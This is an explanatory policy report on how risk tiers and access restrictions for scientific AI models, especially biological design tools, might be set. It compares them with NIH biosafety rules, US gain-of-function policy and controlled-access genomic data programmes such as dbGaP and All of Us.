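# Risk tiers for scientific AI models, and who decides which capabilities are restricted

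## What are scientific AI models, and what does it mean to restrict one?

A scientific AI model is an AI system that researchers build for science or use in their work. Some predict the shape of a protein, some propose candidate drugs, and others answer questions in plain English about almost any experiment. Most pose no serious danger, but a few, mostly in biology, could help someone cause large-scale harm. Companies, research institutions, expert groups and governments have therefore begun to sort models, their training data and their users into risk tiers, and to limit access at the higher tiers.

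### Tools, general-purpose models and agents

A biological AI tool learns from biological data instead of ordinary text. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) includes genetic sequences, protein structures and images in that data. Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3*, for example, predicts the three-dimensional structure of biological molecules and gives a measure of confidence with each prediction. A biochemist might use it for a first look at an enzyme before starting laboratory work.

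A general-purpose model, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, works in ordinary language across many subjects. A student whose enzyme test has failed can describe the procedure to it and ask what probably went wrong. An agent is a general-purpose model with added planning, memory, use of outside tools and the ability to carry out complex work without supervision, according to *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes one example, CRISPR-GPT, a team of language-model agents that plans gene-editing experiments and writes the protocols. Junior researchers have successfully edited genes with its help.

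The distinction between language models and biological tools as separate sources of risk goes back at least to *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023). According to Halstead's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, the distinction matters for policy because chatbots might help novices learn what experts already know, whereas some biological tools could advance the scientific frontier and make worse attacks possible. A handful of companies build the leading general-purpose models, while biological tools come from many research groups in many countries, often on small budgets. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Langenkamp and colleagues, 2023) put the cost of training RoseTTAFold, a popular protein-structure tool, at about $10,000, against a reported $63 million for GPT-4. A rule that applies only to models trained with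 very large amounts of computing power will miss most biological tools.

Language-model agents are weakening this division. Halstead thought novices were unlikely to use biological tools successfully because the tools required both scientific knowledge and programming skill. By July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum could cite tests in which agents performed the first steps of choosing and operating several of these tools. The Forum is concerned that an agent and a tool together may have abilities that nobody notices when testing either one alone. A scheme that grades models one at a time could miss those abilities.

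### Dual use

Knowledge or technology is "dual use" when it serves both beneficial and harmful ends, and vaccine design is probably the clearest case. A vaccine teaches the immune system to recognise some part of a virus. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) describes how designers now often choose that part by studying antibodies that neutralise the virus and working out which spots on the viral particle make the best targets. But viruses change, which can make a vaccine less effective. Researchers at Harvard Medical School built a tool called EVE-Vax to anticipate such changes, and used it to cheaply engineer hundreds of new versions of the COVID-19 virus's spike protein for vaccine development. They also showed that the tool could have predicted considerable immune escape from the Omicron booster.

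A vaccine maker needs to know which changes to a pathogen would defeat the current vaccine, and so would someone who wanted to defeat it. Similarly, Hanke and colleagues note that a model that designs antibodies against influenza could equally help a virus bind to the cells it infects. The same ability serves both uses, so a developer who removes it loses the medical benefit along with the hazard. CEPI funds vaccine development and wants vaccines ready within 100 days of a new threat. In *Responsibly unleashing artificial intelligence in pandemic preparedness*, it says it invests in AI design tools and warns that people could misuse them.

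The term can loosely cover much ordinary biology, so policy writers use a narrower one, "capability of concern", for something a model can do that experts judge could contribute to large-scale harm.

### The parts of a model, and why release is permanent

A model has several parts, and a developer can share some and keep others. The code builds or runs the model, the training data are the examples it learns from, and the weights are the numbers that result from training. Anyone who has both the weights and the code can run the model on their own machines. A developer can also offer hosted access, where it runs the model on its own computers and lets users send in requests.

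Anyone may download the code for Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* under an open licence, and the reference databases it uses are public. Researchers must ask Google for the weights, which it provides at its sole discretion and only for non-commercial use. People who just want predictions can use a website, also for non-commercial work, which handles a more limited set of molecules. "Open" and "closed" are therefore rough terms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, guided by more than 100 experts, sets out seven levels of access, from models that nobody outside the company can use to models whose weights, data and code anyone may download and change.

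Public release of the weights is the important line on that scale because nobody can reverse it. A hosting site can delete its copy, which will stop many casual users, but other people may have saved the file or posted it elsewhere. The developer cannot force a correction onto those copies or see how people use them. Built-in safeguards offer limited protection because anyone with the weights can weaken them by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on new examples.

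Fine-tuning has already partly undone a restriction on Evo 2, a model that reads and generates DNA sequences. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans out of its training data as a precaution, then released the model and its code openly, as Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* recounts. Another team fine-tuned the public version on 110 human-infecting viruses. According to Chan and colleagues, the resulting model had a modest ability to identify virus variants that escape immunity. The original developers had no way to prevent this.

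Open release also has large benefits. Other scientists can check and adapt the work, laboratories with little money can use models they couldn't afford to train, and hospitals can keep sensitive data on their own machines. For a model too weak to be dangerous, these benefits may well outweigh the added risk. Someone could also steal weights that a developer keeps private, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no publicly documented theft as of December 2025.

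### Where a restriction can apply

Moulange and colleagues listed 25 possible measures across the life of a biological tool. The main ones act at six points: the data, the training, the weights, the users, the outputs, and the physical step of ordering DNA.

The first way to restrict a model is to limit its training data. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that Evo 2 and the protein model ESM3 both did worse on virus-related tasks when their developers excluded viral data. Training itself can also be restricted, before the model exists. Hanke and colleagues want reviewers to weigh risks against benefits at this stage, and think this is feasible because so many biological tools have a declared purpose from the start. A funder could then attach conditions to its money.

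After training, the developer can restrict a model by withholding its weights or choosing who can use it. Managed access means giving a model or dataset only to people who meet stated conditions. CEPI intends to use managed access for its Pandemic Preparedness Engine, a platform for users including vaccine researchers and public health officials. Its access tiers would be based on the dual-use risk of each dataset or tool.

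Restrictions on outputs block particular requests or answers. Developers of general-purpose models train them to refuse harmful requests and add filters. Chan and colleagues argue that this approach works poorly for biological tools. A model that takes in one protein sequence and returns another has no representation of the user's intent and so no basis for refusing.

A designed sequence remains a computer file until someone makes the DNA, which commercial suppliers do to order. Only some suppliers compare orders with databases of hazardous sequences and check who the customer is. AI-assisted design makes this screening harder because a redesigned sequence may not closely resemble anything in the database. Updated screening software has improved detection substantially, but people can use small benchtop machines to make DNA without going through a supplier.

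Of these restrictions, DNA order screening and control over any sensitive data needed for fine-tuning remain largely effective after a developer releases a model's weights. Limits on users and outputs mostly stop working, because they depend on the developer running the model.

### What makes a tiering scheme

A tiering scheme needs a rule for classifying, a control for each class, and someone who assigns the class. Bloomfield and colleagues propose Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), which classify pathogen data by what an AI model could reasonably be expected to learn from them. The controls would range from no restrictions at BDL-0, which would cover the vast majority of biological data, to advance screening and work inside a secure computing system at BDL-4. The lead researcher would classify the data before collecting them, and an institutional or regional committee would review the decision.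 A new national board would write the rules and review the more concerning types of experiment itself.

Other proposals are vaguer about who does the assigning. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) listed worrying capabilities and argued for testing models for them before deployment. At the time, AI companies had no common approach to such tests for biological models, and neither the US nor the UK government had released a standard method.

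Schemes also differ in what they classify. Laboratory biosafety rules sort experiments. The Global Risk Index, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe published in 2025, scores individual tools. Company access programmes sort users.

| What the scheme classifies | Example | Rule | Control | Who assigns the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Laboratory biosafety levels | Danger of the work | Four sets of laboratory precautions | Researcher and institutional committee |
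| Capability | Pannu and colleagues' list | Potential to help create pandemic-capable agents | Testing before deployment, then safeguards | No settled body |
| Tool | Global Risk Index | Capabilities open to misuse, and ease of access | Advice to developers and funders | The index's researchers |
| Dataset | Biosecurity Data Levels | What a model could learn from the data | Access conditions that tighten by level | Researcher, committee and proposed board |
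| User | Company access programmes | Whether the user passes vetting | Entry to restricted products | The company |

The choice of what to restrict matters because most of these options are proxies for the harm people fear. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that a model's abilities stay close to the content of its data. They concede that some models already predict how well a virus will thrive from sequences alone, without the laboratory measurements that the scheme's higher levels are meant to protect. The scheme would need revision, they say, if models came to generalise well from such limited data. Capabilities are closer to the harm, but nobody can measure them until the model exists. Lists of named pathogens are easy to apply, but Pannu and colleagues reject them as a basis for testing AI, arguing that modern biotechnology can move traits between organisms and that a fixed list will miss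 new threats.

Chan and colleagues set their tiers by capability, accessibility and consequence together, because capability alone does not determine risk. Outsiders have little opportunity to misuse a powerful tool that only its makers can run, and even a tool that anyone can download may do little harm if it only sorts images of cells. They rate protein design as a moderate risk in isolation, but raise the rating when the user can also obtain synthetic DNA, works inside a trusted institution, or hands the laboratory work to an autonomous system. On this view, a tier can go out of date when circumstances change. They call their tiers a heuristic for coordinating governance and do not claim to have validated them as a measurement.

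Another question is how much risk a new model adds beyond that of the tools already in circulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this "marginal risk" and warns that a series of releases, each adding an acceptable amount, can together produce a large increase.

### Why biology comes first

Most of the schemes concern biology, mainly because pathogens can be contagious. Pannu and colleagues argue that toxins and pathogens that do not spread from person to person, however dangerous, are self-limited, unlike a pandemic. Biologists also had decades of rules on dual-use experiments to borrow from, and Pannu and colleagues derived their list of AI capabilities from one set of these rules.

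AI safety work covers chemical risks less consistently than biological ones. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks address both chemical and biological weapons, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that chemical risks have received less attention in testing. In one early demonstration, researchers took a drug-discovery model designed to avoid toxic molecules and redirected it to propose them. Chan and colleagues place drug screening in their moderate tier for this reason. The Biosecurity Data Levels don't address chemical risks, since every level above BDL-0 refers to viruses.

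Proposals cover automated laboratories, where robots carry out experiments under software control, more than enforceable rules do. The need for physical skill still seems to be a barrier to misuse. Chan and colleagues cite a randomised study of 153 people in which access to mid-2025 language models did not significantly improve novices' completion of laboratory tasks. In another study, on computer-based biology tasks, novices with AI help were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Robots could narrow this gap between laboratory and computer-based tasks, and a language model has already written scripts that directed a laboratory robot to assemble DNA correctly. Chan and colleagues put autonomous experiments in their high tier and call for human authorisation at safety-critical steps, but they judge current controls on such systems weak. Cloud laboratories, which customers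 pay to use remotely, raise the same problem.

### Who decides

Companies decide which of their own models to release, in what form and to whom. Consortia, such as the Frontier Model Forum for AI companies, develop shared definitions and practices. Universities and other research institutions have committees with narrower jobs: an institutional biosafety committee (IBC) reviews work with engineered genetic material, an institutional review board (IRB) reviews studies of human participants, and a data access committee (DAC) decides who may use a protected dataset. Funders can refuse a grant or set conditions on it. Regulators can make legally binding rules, but in June 2026 Hanke and colleagues reported finding none aimed at reducing the misuse of biological AI models. For most of these tools, the developers still decide whether to publish the weights.

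## How does biosafety oversight sort experiments by risk?

In the early 1970s biologists had just learned to join genetic material from different species, and no rules governed the work. Some of them worried about what the resulting microbes might do. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg publicly asked colleagues to hold off on certain experiments. The following February about 140 researchers met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could restart. They agreed that most experiments should go ahead, with precautions matched to the estimated danger, and biosafety oversight still follows that principle.

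The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, had by then set up a Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC). The RAC turned the Asilomar recommendations into detailed rules, which NIH issued in 1976 as the NIH Guidelines. It also reviewed the most sensitive experiments for decades. MIT's *NIH Guidelines Cheat Sheet* (2013) lists RAC review as a requirement for the top class of experiment, but under the version of the Guidelines that NIH issued in April 2024, the NIH director and a local committee decide.

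Asilomar's organisers wanted to prevent accidents and deliberately kept biological weapons off the agenda. Reviewers in the system they started mostly ask whether an organism could escape or infect someone. The US government added separate rules on misuse much later. Most proposed tiers for AI models address misuse, but they borrow their structure from this system, which was designed to prevent accidents.

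### Risk groups and biosafety levels

The Guidelines rank organisms by risk group and precautions by biosafety level. Both scales have four steps, and they are easy to confuse because their numbers often match.

Risk Group 1 organisms do not cause disease in healthy adults. Risk Group 2 organisms cause disease that is rarely serious and that doctors can often prevent or treat. Risk Group 3 covers serious or lethal disease for which treatment or prevention may exist, and Risk Group 4 covers serious or lethal disease for which there is usually neither. The ranking therefore depends partly on which treatments and vaccines exist, and a good new vaccine could in principle move an organism to a lower group.

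A biosafety level (BSL) is a package of working practices, safety equipment and building features. A BSL-1 laboratory is similar to an ordinary teaching laboratory. At BSL-4, staff work in sealed suits or with sealed cabinets, in a specially built facility.

A local risk assessment connects the two scales. The researcher starts from the organism's risk group and then considers what she will do with it: how much she will grow, whether the procedure could put droplets into the air, whether animals are involved, and whether a genetic change makes the organism more or less dangerous. For HIV, for example, the recommended containment depends on the work. NIH recommends BSL-2 for handling blood samples from patients. Someone who concentrates the virus can stay in a BSL-2 room but should add BSL-3 practices and equipment, and industrial volumes need a full BSL-3 facility.

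NIH calls risk assessment "ultimately a subjective process", and assessing engineered organisms is one example. When an organism contains sequences from several sources and has no obvious parent, reviewers may start from the highest risk group among the sources and initially assume that each sequence will do what it did in its original host. They then have to consider whether the combination could be more dangerous than any of its parts. The Frontier Model Forum has a similar concern about combining an agent with a biological tool when both look safe alone.

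### One experiment, from the form to the bench

Suppose a microbiologist at an American university wants to give *Salmonella* a gene for a fluorescent protein to watch the bacteria move through infected cells. She first classifies the experiment. *Salmonella* belongs to Risk Group 2, and engineering a Risk Group 2 organism always requires approval before starting, and usually BSL-2 containment. She registers the project with her institutional biosafety committee (IBC), listing the source and nature of the inserted DNA, the organism that will receive it, the protein that will be made and the precautions she plans.

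The institutional biosafety committee (IBC) independently assesses what containment the researcher needs and reviews her facilities, procedures and training. It must have at least five members, including at least two who represent the surrounding community and have no other tie to the university. Members may not review a project that they work on or have a direct financial interest in. Since June 2025, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page, universities have had to post the minutes of IBC meetings on a public website.

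Most of what the Guidelines cover stops at this local level or below it. The main classes run roughly as follows.

| Experiment | Who must approve it before work starts |
|---|---|
| Giving a microbe drug resistance that it does not acquire naturally, if this could make disease harder to control | NIH director and IBC, after a period for public comment |
| Cloning genes for the most potent toxins | NIH's Office of Science Policy and IBC |
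| Putting engineered genetic material into people | IBC at the trial site, plus any other regulators |
| Engineering a disease-causing microbe, and much work with whole animals | IBC |
| Work in which every component comes from harmless microbes | Nobody; the researcher notifies the IBC when she starts |
| Exempt work that poses no significant risk | Nobody |

Two other kinds of decision go to the national level. A researcher who wants less containment than the Guidelines specify generally needs NIH's agreement. And if the Guidelines don't explicitly cover an experiment, the IBC cannot authorise it until NIH has set the containment. Sending unfamiliar cases to a national body by default seems sensible for any tiering scheme that expects to meet cases it didn't foresee.

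If the committee refuses the *Salmonella* project, the microbiologist cannot start, but she can change her plan and resubmit it. The Guidelines require the committee to notify her of the outcome. Their sections on committees and investigators describe no appeal to NIH and leave local procedure to the university. Even the NIH director's approval would not override the refusal, because experiments the director approves still need the committee's consent.

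If she goes ahead anyway, NIH can suspend or end its funding for other engineered-DNA research at her university, or require the university to get NIH's permission for every such project. A university that receives NIH money for this kind of research must apply the Guidelines to all such research it conducts, whoever funds it, but a company that receives none can choose whether to follow them.

### Research that someone could misuse

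The Guidelines do not require an IBC to consider what other people could do with an experiment's published results. In 2004, the National Research Council's Fink report recommended special review for "experiments of concern", and the government adopted a policy in 2012. The policy required extra review only if a project involved at least one of 15 listed agents and toxins and at least one of seven listed types of experiment, such as making an agent more transmissible.

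A policy of May 2024 kept this structure and expanded it into two categories. Category 1 covered work with a much longer list of agents and toxins, where researchers could expect one of nine worrying outcomes and someone could misuse the results with little modification. Category 2 covered work that could be expected to create or use a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. The university and the funding agency reviewed Category 1 work, and Category 2 work also went to the federal department for review.

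On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace it. The order concerned "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a disease-causing agent more harmful or more transmissible. According to a notice the University of Maine passed on to its researchers, NIH then announced it would end funding for such work in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend funding elsewhere until the new policy was issued. The new policy took more than fourteen months to arrive.

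The U.S. Government's replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), drops the list of agents in favour of a general test. Research counts as dangerous gain-of-function if it seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, and if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making an agent more harmful, helping it resist treatment or immunity, changing which hosts it infects, and recreating an extinct agent. The federal government will not fund dangerous gain-of-function research. Research that might meet the test can go ahead if a new national review body finds that it does not. A separate category restricts research abroad based on where the work happens and who does it.

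The first condition is broad. For example, scientists often adapt a virus to mice to test a vaccine, and this changes the virus's host range. The second condition will therefore probably determine how most experiments are classified, and applying it requires judgement. ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, says in its official summary that the change replaces "complex and subjective policies" with a clear standard. That is hard to reconcile with the text, under which research "has the potential" for an outcome if relevant experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood". Researchers could look up whether an organism was on the old lists, although those lists missed new threats.

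The researcher is again the first to classify the proposed work, and must state in writing whether it meets the definitions. If it might, she and a local review entity of at least five experts analyse the risks and benefits. A designated university official certifies the application, the funding agency checks it, and the national body makes a final recommendation to the agency, ideally within 90 days. That body may also audit up to a quarter of all "no" answers each year. A researcher or institution can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years over a false answer or a failure to report dangerous work that arises unexpectedly.

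These penalties give researchers a reason to avoid borderline work, including work that would help with vaccines. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) quotes infectious disease experts who fear that the restrictions will weaken preparedness for future outbreaks. But the policy lets reviewers weigh the benefits of medical countermeasures and permits expedited review in emergencies, so the size of this effect will depend heavily on how cautious the national body is.

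### What applies in late 2026, and to whom

The July policy has replaced the 2024 one, but it was to be phased in. Agencies had until mid-October to establish the national review body and until mid-November to issue guidance. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to form their local review entities. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from late July, kept potential gain-of-function projects paused until the agency's own requirements were in place, and the pause was still in effect in early September.

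The ban does not cover purely computational work. A researcher may develop models, or use them to design new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person of concern. The policy applies when she proposes to create or modify an organism that she designed on a computer. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the administration chose to have an interagency group monitor the field instead of restricting funds. A laboratory could therefore use a federal grant to train a model that predicts which changes let a virus evade a vaccine. The policy would apply if the laboratory then proposed to build the variants.

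Computational biologists may still have to do the paperwork, because the U.S. Government policy counts bioinformatics as life sciences research and requires researchers to check all such research against its definitions. Someone applying for a grant to build a biological AI tool probably still has to sign the statement, even if the work almost never meets those definitions.

The select agent rules, by contrast, are binding law. They apply to anyone who possesses, uses or transfers listed organisms or toxins, whoever funds the work. A laboratory must register with the government before holding one, the FBI vets the people who will have access, and someone who knowingly keeps a listed agent without registering can go to prison. The July policy does not change these rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*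 (2025) notes that no overarching federal law governs laboratory biosafety with enforceable penalties, and that privately funded research is mostly not covered by federal policy outside the select agent programme. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that the government also knows little about work it doesn't fund.

Conditions on federal grants could apply to many of the university groups that build biological AI tools. The companies that build the leading general-purpose models do not depend on NIH grants, so copying the NIH system for AI would not cover them.

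NIH is rewriting the Guidelines. It announced the reform in September 2025 and published a draft in its *Request for Comment* (2026) the following August, with comments open until 19 October. NIH (2026) had planned to publish the final policy that autumn. The draft allows six months between publication and taking effect, so even a final version issued the day after comments closed would not apply until April 2027. The existing Guidelines therefore still govern laboratories at the end of 2026.

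The biggest proposed change is in scope. The present Guidelines cover engineered genetic material, so a laboratory that grows an unmodified pathogen can fall outside them. The draft would cover natural human pathogens, genetically modified cells and organisms other than plants, and toxins. It would also let an IBC assign low-risk projects to one member or a small group, which the current rules forbid, according to a comparison of the two texts by NIH (2026). Universities would have to post incident reports publicly. NIH has also asked whether risk groups are still a useful starting point when researchers modify the organism.

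The draft mentions AI only in connection with what people make with it. A "novel agent" includes an organism made using synthetic biology together with AI, and if no containment level exists for it, NIH must set one before an IBC can approve the work. The draft covers research in physical laboratories, so it doesn't apply to training or releasing a model. Under both the draft and the July policy, federal review begins when someone plans to make the agent.

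### Accidents as well as misuse

Discussion of AI and biology has focused on deliberate attacks. In GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* (August 2026), Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman argue that accidents deserve more attention. Laboratory accidents are frequent, though usually much less serious than an attack would be, and they have occurred in both legitimate research and illicit weapons programmes. AI lets more people attempt more ambitious biology, and do it faster. If the accident rate per experiment stays the same, more experiments will mean more accidents.

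The rate might also get worse. Sudarshan and Hersman are particularly concerned about a "gray zone" of hobbyists, new entrants and poorly funded laboratories that work with dangerous materials at the edge of the usual rules. They may have no biosafety officer or committee. Screening users for bad intent would let most of them through, because they mean no harm or their intentions are unclear.

The record of laboratory accidents is well established, but AI's effect on it is a forecast, inferred from rising volume. AI could also reduce accidents, for example by catching errors in a protocol or moving people away from the bench. The inference is still reasonable, and the proposed measures would be useful even if it proved only partly right.

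GovAI recommends four early steps. Developers would require a biosafety certificate or assurance from users who want managed access to models with high-risk biological capabilities. A central registry would collect incidents and near misses involving AI. Insurers, funders and investors would consider biosafety standards before committing money. Automated laboratories would get containment standards, including rules for when an experiment must stop for review.

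The certificate is the most interesting of these because it would connect the two systems. An AI company can't easily inspect a customer's laboratory, but a university's biosafety office can, and the company could rely on its judgement. But many small companies, and laboratories in countries without a similar system, would have no certificate. As for the registry, NIH's draft already proposes a national centre where institutions could report near misses voluntarily and confidentially. Extending that centre's work to AI-related incidents might be easier than starting another body. Sudarshan and Hersman see all this as a foundation for measures against deliberate misuse, not a substitute for them.

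### An organism in a laboratory and a model on the internet

The comparison between organisms and models is weaker for containment. A flask of virus is in one place, so staff can lock the room, count the vials and destroy the stock, and anyone who wants a sample has to get it from somebody. A model's weights are a file, and once the developer has published them, it can no longer contain them in these ways.

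The contrast is only partial, because a contagious organism also copies itself and nobody can recall it once it has spread. BSL-4 laboratories exist for this reason. The larger difference in practice is that biologists contain dangerous organisms by default and treat an escape as a failure, while developers of academic biological tools usually publish them so that other scientists can use them. Biosafety levels describe how to work safely with something that stays contained, so they are of little use for tools whose makers intend to release them.

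The biosafety analogy works much better for hosted models than for open weights. The developer of a hosted model controls the computers, knows something about the users, can keep records and can withdraw access. These controls roughly correspond to a laboratory's restricted entry, training requirements and logbook. For open weights, the part of biosafety worth copying is the review before work begins. NIH defines the "initiation" of research as the moment when engineered molecules enter an organism, cell or virus. A scheme for models would need an equally definite moment, such as the start of training or the publication of weights.

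Biosafety also relies on biological containment, the use of strains or DNA carriers that survive poorly outside the laboratory. NIH says that good design can cut the chance of spread by many orders of magnitude. The nearest equivalent for AI models is leaving dangerous data out of training. This looks weaker, since fine-tuning partly reversed its effect in Evo 2.

Risk groups rest on a long record of patients, outbreaks and treatments, and nobody has a comparable record for AI models. An IBC also reviews a specific project, with a named researcher, a room and a purpose, while a reviewer deciding whether to release a model's weights has to consider every project that anyone might later use the model for. People trust biosafety levels partly because the questions under review are so narrow, and that trust would not automatically carry over to levels for AI, whoever did the reviewing.

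Separating hazard from precautions seems worth copying. In biosafety, a risk group is only a starting point, and the same virus can call for different precautions in two rooms of one building. The Biosecurity Data Levels, by contrast, tie each level directly to a set of access conditions. A hosted model could similarly have a fixed hazard rating while its controls vary, as in biosafety. A user might need few checks to get help interpreting a published paper, but many to connect the same model to an automated laboratory.

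## How do privacy rules control research data, and could pathogen data be treated the same way?

Medical researchers have long had to share data that could harm people if it were public. A genome can reveal a disease risk or unexpected parentage, and a person cannot change their genome once it has been exposed. But geneticists find most links between genes and disease by comparing thousands of people, so their research depends on sharing genomes. Over about twenty years, funders and hospitals have developed ways to let some people use such data and keep others out. Bloomfield and colleagues drew on this experience when they designed the Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) for pathogen data.

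### Controlled access to human genomes

In 2003 NIH began asking researchers who sought more than $500,000 in direct costs to plan how they would share their data. In 2007 it removed that threshold for studies that scan many people's genomes for links to disease, and in 2014 it extended the expectation to genome sequencing. According to the National Academies, NIH acted partly because journals were publishing findings that nobody could reproduce. An NIH database called dbGaP stores and redistributes much of the data, with identifying details removed.

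Suppose a geneticist wants dbGaP data on childhood leukaemia. She describes her planned study, and a data access committee (DAC) decides whether it is a legitimate scientific use. If the committee approves, she accepts terms that forbid her to share the data with anyone not named in her request and require her to destroy them when the project closes. Access typically lasts a year, after which she reports her progress and applies to renew. If she later wants to use the same data for another project, the committee reviews that request too.

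Only federal employees sit on the NIH committee. The National Academies report that researchers disliked this because it gave them no say over data they had contributed. Requests also came from around the world, and it was unclear whether the contributors wanted foreign organisations to have data on US residents. NIH has since barred institutions in "countries of concern" from its controlled-access repositories. The UK government's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) tells publicly funded holders of genomic data what to consider when someone abroad applies for access.

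### The All of Us tiers

All of Us, an NIH programme that collects health data from volunteers across the United States, approves researchers instead of projects. In June it had more than 747,000 participants and over 535,000 genomes (NIH, 2026).

The All of Us Research Program's *Data Access Tiers* describes three tiers. Anyone can browse the Public Tier, which contains only summary figures. The Registered Tier has data on individuals from health records, surveys and wearable devices, with some details made less precise or left out. The Controlled Tier adds genomes, more demographic detail and the true dates of events. By July 2026 the program's *Glossary* also listed a Controlled Tier Plus, which holds even more sensitive data and requires a further application.

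A researcher can enter the Registered or Controlled Tier only if her institution has signed an agreement taking responsibility for her conduct. More than a thousand institutions had signed by December 2024. She must also complete training, pass an exam and accept a code of conduct. The programme then issues a "data passport" that she can use for many projects. She must publish a description of each project, but she doesn't need a committee to approve it. A Resource Access Board audits projects afterwards and looks into complaints, and researchers can appeal its findings.

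The passport saves a lot of time. According to an October 2025 guide from YSPH DSDE, a data group at the Yale School of Public Health, All of Us typically processed applications in one to two weeks. But the programme has to trust its users more in return. FedTech's *Why Agencies Handling Genomic Data Need Identity-Focused Access Governance* (2026) reports that federal auditors found significant security gaps at All of Us, and that NIH agreed to add technical barriers against downloading participants' records. The code of conduct already forbade such downloads, so the programme had evidently been relying in part on users to obey it.

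### Secure computing and the Five Safes

All of Us researchers work in a trusted research environment (TRE), a secure computing system where approved researchers run their code on the data and can take away results but not the data. OpenSAFELY works the same way for health records in England, and keeps a public log of every job that researchers run on real data. The United States built a similar system for COVID-19 records during the pandemic.

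Most of these environments follow a checklist called the Five Safes, which Bloomfield and colleagues would adapt for pathogens:

- **Safe people:** the operator checks who the researchers are and may require training.
- **Safe projects:** each use serves the public interest and fits the terms of access.
- **Safe data:** researchers get only the detail that their question requires.
- **Safe settings:** the work happens on isolated machines with no incoming internet connection.
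- **Safe outputs:** someone checks the results before they leave.

A stricter check can make up for a looser one. An operator might allow more detailed data in a more tightly sealed system, or accept a wider range of projects from users it knows well. Some checks are simple to apply. All of Us, for instance, forbids researchers to publish any participant count between 1 and 20, or figures from which a reader could work out such a count, and a checker can enforce most of that rule with arithmetic.

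### Who judges how sensitive the data are

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, offers two ways to show that medical records no longer identify anyone. A hospital can remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names and phone numbers, or it can keep some of them and have a qualified expert determine that the risk of identifying someone is very small. Removing the listed identifiers requires little judgement, so two hospitals with the same records should reach the same answer. Expert review can preserve more useful detail, but experts might disagree.

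Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the level of scrutiny depends on what an organisation plans to do with the data. The organisation must carry out an impact assessment before any use likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, which normally includes large-scale work with health or genetic data. It describes the planned use, considers whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks and safeguards. It must ask its data protection officer for advice, if it has one, but it makes the judgement itself. It has to consult the national regulator, which can forbid the work, only if a high risk remains after the safeguards, so most decisions stay with the organisation.

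Genomes are difficult under either approach because the sequence itself can identify someone even after the name is removed. In a December 2025 draft policy, NIH (2025) proposed requiring controlled access for human genomic data and ten other types of data, including face scans and precise locations. Researchers could share these data openly if participants had explicitly agreed and the university judged the risk very low, or if a law or treaty called for it. A repository that only asked users to register would not count as controlled access.

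The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA, 2026) asked NIH for a flexible framework based on risk instead of rigid data types. The choice between them is similar to the one between HIPAA's two routes. Fixed types are predictable but will sometimes restrict harmless data, while a flexible test needs people at every university who can apply it well.

The draft does not apply to research that generates only non-human data. NIH's privacy rules do not cover pathogen data, but they could serve as a model for handling it.

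### When a model carries its data

A generative model can memorise parts of its training data and reveal them later, as NIH warned in 2025. A researcher who shares a model trained on people's genomes might therefore unintentionally share the genomes too.

NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) deals with this by treating a generative model and its weights as derivatives of the controlled-access data used to train it. Approved researchers may still build such a model if NIH has approved that use. They may share it only with collaborators who also have approval, and they may not keep it after the project closes, though they can apply to renew the project. They may not paste the data into a public chatbot. NIH called these limits temporary and promised guidance, but by August 2026 it had listed no replacement. All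 of Us had a similar rule when the National Academies reviewed it. Researchers could train a model inside its system but could not take the model out.

These rules are the closest precedent for restricting a scientific AI model because of the data it was trained on. They are blunt, since they apply whether or not a particular model has memorised any of that data.

The reason for privacy rules applies only partly to pathogen data. The privacy worry is that a model will reveal a particular person's record, and a training method that reliably prevented memorisation would remove most of it. A model trained on pathogen data could be dangerous without reproducing any records, because the danger comes from the general patterns it has learned. Better privacy techniques would therefore do little to make a pathogen model safer, though they might one day let NIH relax its rule for genomes.

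### Delays and refusals

Controlled access can be slow. *Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data* (Learned, Durbin and colleagues, 2019) describes the experience of Treehouse, a project at the University of California, Santa Cruz, that compares a child's tumour with more than 11,000 others to look for treatments. A straightforward application took two to three months on average, and a complicated one up to six. After finding a dataset, the team needed five to six months on average to get access and prepare the data.

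Committees caused only part of this. The university's lawyers had to review the agreements, and many datasets were poorly labeled. In one case the team waited a few months for permission, then downloaded the files and found the wrong kind of data. A request to a Canadian partner took over six months and needed approval from Canada's finance ministry. These examples also come from several repositories, not just NIH's.

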